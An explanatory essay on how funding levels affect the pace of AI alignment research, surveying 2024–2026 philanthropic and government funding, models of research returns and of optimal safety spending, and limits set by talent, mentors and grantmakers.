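# How funding levels affect the pace of AI alignment research

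## What alignment funding is and how much there is

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Universities, nonprofit laboratories, government institutes and AI companies do it. Philanthropic foundations pay for much of the work outside the companies, and governments pay for some of it. Funding has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a US organization and the field's largest philanthropic funder. It more than doubled its commitments between 2024 and 2025, and expected to commit nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. People in the field disagree about how much the extra money speeds up the research.

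The UK AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, adds the conditions that the systems should cause no unintended harm while carrying out a task and that people should still be able to supervise and control them. AI safety research is a wider field that includes alignment research, evaluating models for dangerous abilities, protecting models against theft and attack, and preventing misuse. Capability research is work that makes AI systems able to do more. Some work belongs to both alignment and capability research. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions brings its behaviour closer to what users want and also makes it a better product.

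Most published funding figures cover AI safety, and few funders separate out alignment. A grant to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the progress of AI, counts as safety spending on a broad definition, but almost nobody would call it alignment spending. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, uses an even broader label, "AI resilience", for one of its programmes. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the programme covers model safety, the protection of young users, and preparation for both natural and AI-enabled biological threats. A total for AI safety that includes the whole programme therefore also includes some pandemic preparedness.

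Totals also depend on when the funder counts the money. A foundation may announce a plan, then commit a grant, then pay it out over several years. Coefficient's grantmakers, for example, recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if their goals are bad. If Coefficient records such a grant in full in the year it commits the money, that year's figure will exceed what Redwood can spend that year.

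### Spending by source

The most reliable philanthropic figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. (Field-building means training, recruiting and supporting researchers rather than funding research directly.) In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude its biosecurity grants, which had passed $150 million for 2026 by publication. They also don't separate alignment from the other work.

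The best available figures for most other philanthropies come from a digest of AI safety funders that circulated in August 2026. Its compiler used public statements and grant lists, and warned that many of the numbers were best guesses.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168M | $351M | over $1B expected | Commitments to technical safety, security and field-building; Coefficient Giving |
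| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | under $30M | over $60M | about $350M, extrapolated | AI safety money it grants or directs; funder digest |
| OpenAI Foundation | about $2M | none | about $250M, estimated | 2024: two safety grants that Observer names; later years: funder digest |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | no figure | $30M | $100M planned | AI safety grants; funder digest |
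| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | no figure | $35M | $30M, midpoint of plan | Mostly AI risk; funder digest |
| Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | no figure | $10M | $20M, estimated | Academic AI safety research; funder digest |
| Alignment Project, led by the UK government | not yet running | over £15M at launch | £27M in total by February | Alignment research only; UK AI Security Institute |
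| Anthropic, internal budget | no figure | no figure | no figure | Coverage of its October 2026 prospectus gives no safety budget |

The digest puts Coefficient's 2025 funding at $400 million, while Coefficient itself reports $351 million. The digest's compiler added up the published grants of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. That total may include work outside the three categories Coefficient counted, and it omits any grants Coefficient did not publish. The first error would raise the total and the second would lower it, so the $49 million gap does not show the size of either.

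The digest's figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but both totals are uncertain. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants of its own, and the digest lists both. About a third of the 2026 total also rests on two extrapolations. For Longview, the compiler took the growth of a running total on its website over the first half of the year and doubled it. For the OpenAI Foundation, the compiler extrapolated from $130 million in grants announced so far and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes. Philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026 therefore seems to be above $1 billion and probably below $2 billion, with an unknown part of it going to alignment.

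Government programmes are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, an average of about £450,000 each if they share the whole fund. The awards cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is trying to build an AI system that gives explanations and has as little drive to act as possible. Another went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check.

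By the time of the awards, the fund had reached £27 million (roughly $35 million), a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August alone. Some of the money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, which has its own row in the table. OpenAI said its money would not influence the choice of projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The US National Science Foundation also combined public and private money when it announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy.

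The British fund may not continue in the same form. On 20 February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the 60 awards and promised a second round in the summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The UK AI Security Institute later told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). The institute also does its own research and has recruited over 100 technical staff, whose cost is not included in the £27 million.

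The companies are the largest gap in the table. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, before it sold shares on the stock market. A prospectus of this kind (the American form is the S-1) sets out a company's finances in detail, but the coverage of Anthropic's has not revealed a safety budget. The largest expense was computing and infrastructure, at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger thezvi, draws ten main points from the document, and a safety budget is not among them.

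AI companies don't disclose how much they spend on safety research, and that amount could greatly change estimates of total funding. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending about $18 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, and 2% of that would equal everything Coefficient committed in 2025. Outsiders can only estimate a company's safety spending by estimating how many of its staff work on safety, multiplying by a typical salary and doubling the result for overheads. A 2023 calculation using this method gave a combined total of about $32 million a year for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the much smaller Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That estimate is of little use now, because it counted 164 employees at Anthropic, which had about 5,300 by September 2026. The method also leaves out most of the computing that companies' safety researchers use.

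### How the money reaches researchers

A project grant pays a particular team for a defined piece of work. The Alignment Project gives grants of this type, worth £50,000 to £1 million each. Core support pays an organisation's general costs and lets its leaders choose the research. Coefficient's largest recent grants, including $160 million for a new alignment organisation named Resolution, are closer to core support.

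Fellowships pay people while they learn the field or move into it, usually under a more experienced researcher, and are one of the main tools of field-building. Prizes reward completed results, so competitors fund their own failed attempts. Compute grants provide computing power or credit for commercial models instead of cash. The Alignment Project offers these too, because many experiments cost more than a university department can afford.

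AI companies also fund safety research from their own budgets. Each company decides how many staff and how much computing power to give to safety, and it can change those amounts without consulting an outside funder. Its researchers can also study models that the public cannot use. When OpenAI announced its gift to the Alignment Project, it said that companies are well suited to work that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models, while outside teams can pursue ideas that fit no company's plans.

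### The money still to come

Shareholders of two AI companies may give a much larger sum. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that spending a tenth of that each year would provide roughly $40 billion annually for all causes. He had "basically no idea" how much would pass through Coefficient, since Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each decide where to give. The share for alignment is just as uncertain. At $37 billion a year, a 1% share would be $370 million, a little more than Coefficient's total for 2025, and a 10% share would be $3.7 billion, which is more than the field has ever had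 available.

The OpenAI Foundation has large assets but has given away only a tiny share of them. At the end of 2025 it held about $140 billion in OpenAI equity and $27 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It paid out $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience but set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over the next year.

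By early December 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese-language report, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. That total covers all the Foundation's causes, and AI resilience is one of the three programmes it lists, alongside life sciences and civil society. More than $125 million is going to scientific datasets for medical research (Mahajan and Trefethen 2026, *Public Data for Health*) and another $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation 2026, *Supporting Communities*). Neither sum pays for alignment research, and it is unclear how much of the rest does. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, which may make alignment grants more likely.

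Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the company matches share donations by staff. Together these commitments would devote about 20 percent of Anthropic's shares to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the IPO offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

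The value of the fund's 5 percent depends on the share price and on which shares are counted. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the company's value at the offer price as $1.1 trillion counting only outstanding shares, and $1.5 trillion including options and similar claims. Five percent of those values is $55 billion and $75 billion. At the $2 trillion valuation the company briefly passed on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, it is $100 billion. The 5 percent would be worth less if the share price fell, and the field has lost promised money before, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022.

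Little of the Anthropic money is available yet. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, until about May 2027, and the co-founders must wait up to 365 days. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple whose fortune finances most of Coefficient's giving, invested early in Anthropic and had already moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. KSL does not connect that stake to any particular grants.

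There is also no promise that the new fund will pay for alignment. Anthropic has mentioned the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic's own safety research will stay inside the company, separate from the fund. For alignment researchers elsewhere, individual donations from staff and founders may matter more than the fund.

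### From money to progress

Suppose that a good part of this money does reach alignment research. Economists would estimate its effect with a production function, a formula that relates what goes into an activity to what comes out. A simple one for research is:

progress per year = k × (researchers)^λ

Here k stands for everything apart from the number of researchers: their skill, their tools, their computing power and how well they choose their problems. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity, the percentage change in progress that follows a one percent change in the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, multiplies it by about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, and has no effect if λ is 0.

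A value of λ between 0 and 1 means diminishing returns, with each additional researcher adding less than the one before. This may happen because teams unknowingly duplicate work, the most promising problems already have people working on them, or later recruits are less suited to the field than earlier ones. In this formula, the next researcher adds λ times what the average researcher contributes, so if λ is 0.5, a newcomer adds half as much as the average researcher. Funding that newcomer can still be an excellent use of money if the research is important enough.

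Money enters the formula indirectly, through the number of researchers it can hire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that funding triples and competition for staff raises pay by 30 percent. The number of researchers then rises by a factor of 3 ÷ 1.3, or about 2.3. With λ at 0.5, yearly progress rises by a factor of the square root of 2.3, or about 1.5. A problem that would have taken ten years at the old rate would take about six and a half.

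The same tripling of funding gives very different results under other assumptions. Progress rises by a factor of only 1.2 if λ is 0.25, and by a factor of 2.3 if λ is 1. If pay had stayed level in the original example, progress would have risen by a factor of 1.7. Doubling progress with λ at 0.5 requires four times as many researchers, which takes 5.2 times as much money with the same 30 percent rise in pay. The tripling is close to what Coefficient expected between 2025 and 2026, but nobody has measured λ for alignment research, partly because there is no agreed unit of alignment progress.

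The formula also assumes that new recruits are useful from their first day and that more work in the field always counts as progress, whatever its direction. It has no separate term for computing power, which money can buy without hiring anyone. Five views of what limits alignment research (money, people, time, computing power, or the direction of the work) differ on the size of λ, what money can buy, and whether a formula of this kind holds at all.

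## The view that more money would speed up the work

People who think money is the main limit say that good alignment projects go unfunded, and that researchers outside the AI companies are short of compute and underpaid. They also say that money is worth more now than in a few years, because organisations need time to grow. In terms of the formula above, they expect extra funding to bring in many more researchers and λ to be well above zero.

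Alignment in the narrow sense received little philanthropic money until recently. Transformer's article *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That is about 7 percent of the $168 million that Coefficient reports for AI safety as a whole that year, though the two figures may use different definitions. Transformer gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

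Coefficient Giving argues that a grant today is worth more to organisations than the same grant in two years, because they need time to hire, expand and plan. Its staff think that AI systems powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, which would leave later grants little time to have any effect. They also expect a wave of new donations and want the field to have organisations that can spend it well. A grant made now would therefore both pay for research and raise the field's absorptive capacity, the amount of new money it can use well in a given time.

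### The Resolution grant

In July 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient, the largest Coefficient has made for AI safety. Of this, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the organisation needs. The founders had aimed to raise $100 million to $150 million, so the unconditional part alone met their goal. Coefficient is the only funder so far, and Resolution plans to seek larger sums from several sources if its methods work.

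Resolution, which launched as Sequent, combines Timaeus with the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the Alignment Project. Timaeus works on alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how systems such as neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to lead research at Timaeus.

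Before anyone trains a system far more capable than people, Resolution's founders want reasons to expect that its good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can test. They think AI companies' methods work in practice but give little idea of when they will fail. Resolution will look for better reasons through mathematical theory and experiments.

The money will pay for people and compute. In its launch post, Resolution aimed for 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. It will pay well above usual nonprofit and university rates, though it won't match the equity AI companies give employees. The compute budget covers the use of AI models for reasoning and chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs. A small part of the unconditional money will go to alignment researchers elsewhere and to shared infrastructure. Divided among 40 to 80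 people, the $108 million comes to between $1.35 million and $2.7 million each, but the announcement gives no time frame for spending it.

Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. It took 12 days from first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve another grant, $10 million to help him set up an institute for AI safety. By comparison, the British Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its awards. Coefficient now usually requires active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates a proposal.

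Research can be slow even when grants are made quickly. Resolution's founders think rigorous theory, which has a reputation for being slow, can move at commercial speed if it has what AI companies have: many strong researchers in close contact, plenty of compute, and short gaps between trying an idea and learning whether it worked. Separate organisations that exchange ideas only every six months will do so very few times if superintelligence arrives in a few years. Resolution therefore wants researchers from different areas in one building, where a partial result in one area can fill a gap in another. It also plans to use AI models to automate part of the research, and expects proofs and experiments together to catch more of the models' mistakes than either would alone.

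Size could also help an organisation get access to the most capable models. AI companies may keep these models private for long periods and share them only with outside groups that have strong security. A large organisation can spread the cost of that security over many projects, while a team of five would have to bear all of it. The founders could have joined an AI company instead, but they think safety research there has settled on too few approaches.

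Resolution acknowledges that it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and it is not confident that automated research will work in time. According to its launch post, a shortage of experienced researchers to found new teams is one reason funding is hard to use, and Resolution may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. The $52 million condition fits that concern, since part of the money depends on whether Resolution can hire.

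### Bigger plans from existing groups

Some established groups have produced much larger plans when a funder asked for them. Coefficient Giving encouraged its strongest grantees to consider what they could do with bigger budgets, including more compute and higher salaries. One of its examples is Redwood Research, which will use a grant of more than $70 million to expand its existing work. Another is Epoch AI, which is receiving $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient gave it in the previous four. Epoch expects to roughly triple its capacity.

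FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies the robustness of AI systems and other safety problems, reported more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, and train at least 20 fellows annually.

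These cases suggest that some groups had based their plans on the money they expected to get. If so, their proposals in years when less money was available understated what they could have done. But a group has good reason to propose a larger budget when its main funder invites one, and a larger plan is not evidence that additional staff will be as productive as existing staff.

### Whether the funding shortage of 2023 still exists

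In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, John Wentworth (2023) described the field as short of money. For years grantmakers had told him they lacked people and projects worth funding, but he wrote in July 2023 that this had reversed over a month or two. Lightspeed Grants, a funding round, had received far more applications that met a basic standard of promise than it could fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported his own work, could no longer afford all the grants it wanted to make. He advised donors to give now and applicants to consider asking for less. He also thought that grants to train and recruit newcomers made less sense when there was too little money for the researchers already applying.

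Wentworth was not a grantmaker, and said that most of his evidence was word of mouth. Several people who replied had more direct knowledge. A representative of the Long-Term Future Fund confirmed that it needed money, and so did someone from FAR.AI. Another commenter blamed the shortage on the collapse of FTX. The exchange's donations, and the promise of more, had drawn people into the field and led to new projects. After the bankruptcy, those projects had to compete for the remaining funding.

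Other replies suggested that the shortage was of grantmakers' time. Open Philanthropy staff had told one commenter that they had too few qualified people to hand out money fast enough. Another commenter noted that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grantmakers apparently worked part-time, made 135 averaging about $38,000. If a small grant takes nearly as much work to assess as a large one, a funder that is short of staff will favour large grants to organisations it already knows. A third commenter pointed out that after FTX failed, Open Philanthropy raised its standard for funding because there was less money overall, as a funder short of money would.

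Wentworth's description no longer fits the largest funder. In its early 2025 call for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. By 2026 the funder, now called Coefficient, was urging grantees to ask for more, the opposite of Wentworth's advice to applicants. It says that its impact is limited mainly by its own staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

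Coefficient expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, so that it can concentrate on those it considers most important. A researcher with a good proposal may therefore go unfunded even though Coefficient, the largest funder, has money to spend. More donations to Coefficient would do little for that researcher. Another funder, or more grantmakers at existing funders, would probably help more.

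### Estimates of how much to spend

Economists have also asked how much society should be willing to pay to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. More spending means less consumption now and a better chance of living to enjoy the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar is worth the same in either use, which gives:

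s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk, and s is the share of income spent on reducing it. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises one percent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times average annual consumption. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so s is a little under 2 percent.

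For the full model, Jones needs to specify how risk falls as spending rises. He assumes diminishing returns:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending x can remove at most a share φ of it, and α sets how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The danger occurs once, after ten years, and future generations get no weight.

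With these assumptions, the model recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The recommendation changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Spending can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9 | 0.93 |
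| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 10% of the removable risk | 0 | 1.00 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

More effective spending can lower the recommended amount, because less money is needed. If spending is ineffective enough, the recommended amount is zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for risk, effectiveness and other assumptions. The recommended amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's summary: "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion, over 150 times the likely upper limit for philanthropic AI safety funding in 2026.

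However, the percentages look too high given the paper's figures. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. In the baseline, spending all of it would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. Even the first dollars, which are the most effective, would return only about 40 cents each. The likely cause is a mismatch of units, since the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats ten years of spending as a single period. If that is right, under the baseline assumptions it would be best to spend nothing. If the risk were 5 percent, the lower of the median estimates Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, spending a year's GDP would give a reduction worth $125,000, and large spending would again be justified.

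Jones's answer depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk from AI, which he assumes rather than measures. The spending in his model covers anything that reduces that risk, so the model gives no separate figure for alignment research. It also doesn't limit how quickly a small field could absorb hundreds of billions of dollars.

Two related models also assume the effect of safety work. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even if the risk from AI is about 1 percent. But they assume the payment removes the risk entirely, so the result is an upper limit on what safety is worth. A real research programme might reduce the risk much less.

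Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a single AI company allocates its compute. He finds that the company should give safety work more compute relative to customers early on, because early knowledge lowers every later risk. This finding supports the argument for acting soon. In one scenario, additional safety compute cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Gan bases this scenario on judgments about risk and does not present the figures as estimates of the real probability.

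*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a well-known proposal published in *Science* in May 2024, calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. It does not model how this spending would affect the pace of research. It also recommends grants, prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

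Bengio and his co-authors argue that larger models alone will not solve the main safety problems, and that more research may help because many of these problems have received so little work. Their only figure for this neglect is an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, which is little evidence about spending and no evidence about how much faster research would go with more money. The one-third share they propose reflects their view that safety deserves funding comparable to that for capabilities, and is not based on a calculation. It would also have to cover much more than alignment, including bias, tests for dangerous abilities and defences against misuse. They say they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

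### Signs that money is the limit

If money is the limit, funders should be turning away proposals that their own reviewers consider good. The best evidence comes from the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) judged every application on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability, then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers made the final choice. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI's £5.6 million let the round fund more projects that had already passed review. That money would cover about 12 average awards.

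That is good evidence that more money led directly to more research, although OpenAI was describing its own gift. It is less clear how many good projects still missed out. The 41 shortlisted proposals that were not funded may have been weaker, and UK AISI has not said how many it would have funded with a larger budget. At the average award, all 41 would have cost about £18 million ($24 million), about a fifteenth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026 alone. If many of them were good, the field had enough money to fund them, but they lacked a funder with the time and interest to take them on.

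Higher pay should also fill vacancies if low pay is keeping people away. Resolution's grant will provide some evidence, because part of it depends on hiring. The benefit also depends on where the recruits come from. When Resolution hires from Timaeus or the UK institute, the field gains no researchers, though the same people may get more done with better pay, more compute and closer colleagues. Hiring from an AI company could help more if its safety teams already have more people than they can use well. In June 2026, Irving told Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast that safety researchers at the companies face diminishing returns and that many should move to governments or nonprofits. He was recruiting for Resolution at the time and gave no figures.

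Finally, large grants should lead to more research. Resolution, Redwood and Epoch received theirs too recently for anyone to compare their work before and after. FAR.AI planned to double its research staff by early 2027 and aims to achieve three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028. Its announcement does not define a breakthrough, so even then it may be hard to tell whether the money sped up the research.

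## The view that people and organisations set the limit

People who think talent is the main limit accept that some good projects go unfunded, but they expect much of any extra money to go unspent until someone can use it. Before a donation becomes research, a grantmaker has to find a project, a research lead decide what to study, senior researchers supervise, managers run the organisation, and trained newcomers do much of the daily work. More funding can add newcomers within a year or two, but adding people who can lead usually takes longer. In the formula above, the number of researchers rises much less than the budget does.

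### How many people work in the field

The best available headcount, from September 2025, found about 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety at 68 organisations, and about 490 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy at 45 organisations. The technical workforce had grown by about 21 percent a year since 2010, and at that rate it would reach roughly 750 by September 2026. With λ at 0.5, 21 percent more researchers means 10 percent more progress per year, compared with 50 percent when funding tripled in the earlier example. Growth may have sped up since the count, because much of the new money arrived later.

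The count lists organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool, with staff numbers estimated from their websites. It misses academics who do safety work outside groups with a safety label, and it seems to miss many Chinese institutes. It puts the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10 people, but a member of the center said the right number was about 18. It lists 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which says it has recruited over 100. It also overcounts by including Apart Research twice.

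Nobody has published a separate count of people working on alignment in the narrow sense. Without the groups that the list classes as evaluation, security or forecasting, the technical total is about 500. That figure is still rough because it includes the staff of training programmes and shared offices.

### Applicants, places and mentors

There is no shortage of applicants. MATS, the best-known training programme, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work. Completed applications rose from 1,184 for its sixth cohort to 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, so the totals overstate the number of new people (MATS, *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 2026).

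*How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), a MATS analysis with no named author, reports that 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7 percent) received offers. Automated screening and scoring cut the pool to 804 before mentors reviewed anyone. The mentors put 189 people on their ranked lists, 63 of whom ended up on a waiting list.

Money is unlikely to be the reason the 63 people on the waiting list missed out. MATS says each fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, plus housing, meals and travel. Stipends and compute for all 63 would have cost $1.7 million, about half a percent of what Coefficient committed in August 2026. Offices, staff and mentors' time are harder to add at short notice. SPAR, a remote, part-time programme that pays no stipend, took about 300 people in one batch. One participant in an online discussion of the two programmes guessed that SPAR's fellows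 have much less impact on average, but nobody in the discussion had measured it.

The number of mentors at MATS has grown quickly. An applicant to the sixth cohort counted 40 mentors in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, and MATS's *Summer 2026* gives 100 mentors for 120 fellows. More people want to mentor than MATS accepts. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers the programme sent into the field was growing only 1.25-fold.

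MATS asks outside advisers to rate would-be mentors. In one round it accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, plus some who scored between 5 and 7 to cover more research areas, according to MATS. The programme therefore lacks mentors its advisers rate highly, and a larger budget doesn't directly produce them. But money can make existing mentors more productive. MATS pays research managers to follow fellows' progress and help them when they get stuck. In the winter of 2023–24, the median mentor estimated that this helped them get 10 percent more done (MATS), which is a modest gain.

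### Research leads and managers

The shortage is worse after the fellowship. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Technical organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise juniors, and this held them back even when they had funding. Each senior researcher can guide only a few newcomers before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations prefer to hire people who need almost no supervision. When judging candidates, they rely heavily on having worked with them or on a trusted colleague's recommendation.

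The organisations had the most difficulty finding people with research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and judge how large a project should be. A three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether someone had it or only worked well under close supervision. AI coding tools may increase the demand for experience, because senior engineers notice and correct badly designed code from these tools that juniors often accept. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

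These findings are impressions from interviews and include no vacancy figures. MATS depends on donations to train researchers. Some of the findings don't support a talent shortage. A few larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules prevented it.

Managers are also scarce. Kidd argues that the field gives researchers more status and often more pay than the people who found and run organisations, which discourages people from taking on those roles. He adds that his post has less evidence behind it than he would like, and that he has an interest in the question because he founded such an organisation. Funders could raise managers' pay immediately, but experience of running a research group takes longer to acquire.

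MATS had 527 alumni by its autumn 2026 call for applications. Of those who graduated before 2025, 80 percent work in AI safety or security, according to MATS (2026), though some of them would have entered the field anyway. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 of 123 alumni credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, and 30 with strengthening their CV (MATS, 2026). Better skills add to what the field can do, whereas a stronger CV may only decide which of two capable people gets a job. Taking part in the survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer.

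### Grantmakers

Very few people decide where the money goes. A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants, though he had spent only 20 minutes on the estimate. At Coefficient, three investigators on the technical safety team handled more than $140 million of grants in 2025, or over $46 million each. The team had tripled in size within about a year, and its grants had grown from $40 million. Its staff, who were judging their own grants, thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If they are right, good proposals had been held up by a shortage of people to assess them.

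When advertising more than ten posts, Coefficient Giving (2026) wrote, "Our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding." Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance there, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says that hiring one fewer usually leaves that money unspent for another year (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). Coefficient closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time finding founders for projects that do not yet exist. It also extended the deadline for its grantmaker posts because too few people had applied, and it often hires fewer people than planned.

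A commenter who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He named five organisations, including MATS and the evaluation group METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient couldn't just fund them. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want money from other funders so that they depend less on Coefficient, and others could use more money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. He said other groups are waiting for staff to assess them, or say soon after a previous grant that they can use more money, when nobody has time to check. Only the last two explanations involve a shortage of grantmakers, and he didn't say how common each one is.

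Grantmaking has a similar mentor problem. In the same discussion, Muehlhauser said that recent graduates had done well as generalist grantmakers, but that Coefficient could take only so many before it needed more experienced managers. Another commenter pointed out that the graduates he named had all come from Harvard or Oxford, so the pool Coefficient hires from may be narrower than its advertisements suggest.

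More grantmakers would ease Coefficient's staff shortage. They could also help with the shortage of people to run promising projects, since they look for founders and encourage researchers to propose new work. Jake Mendel, who makes technical safety grants at Coefficient, stresses in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that grantmakers seek out proposals as well as judge them.

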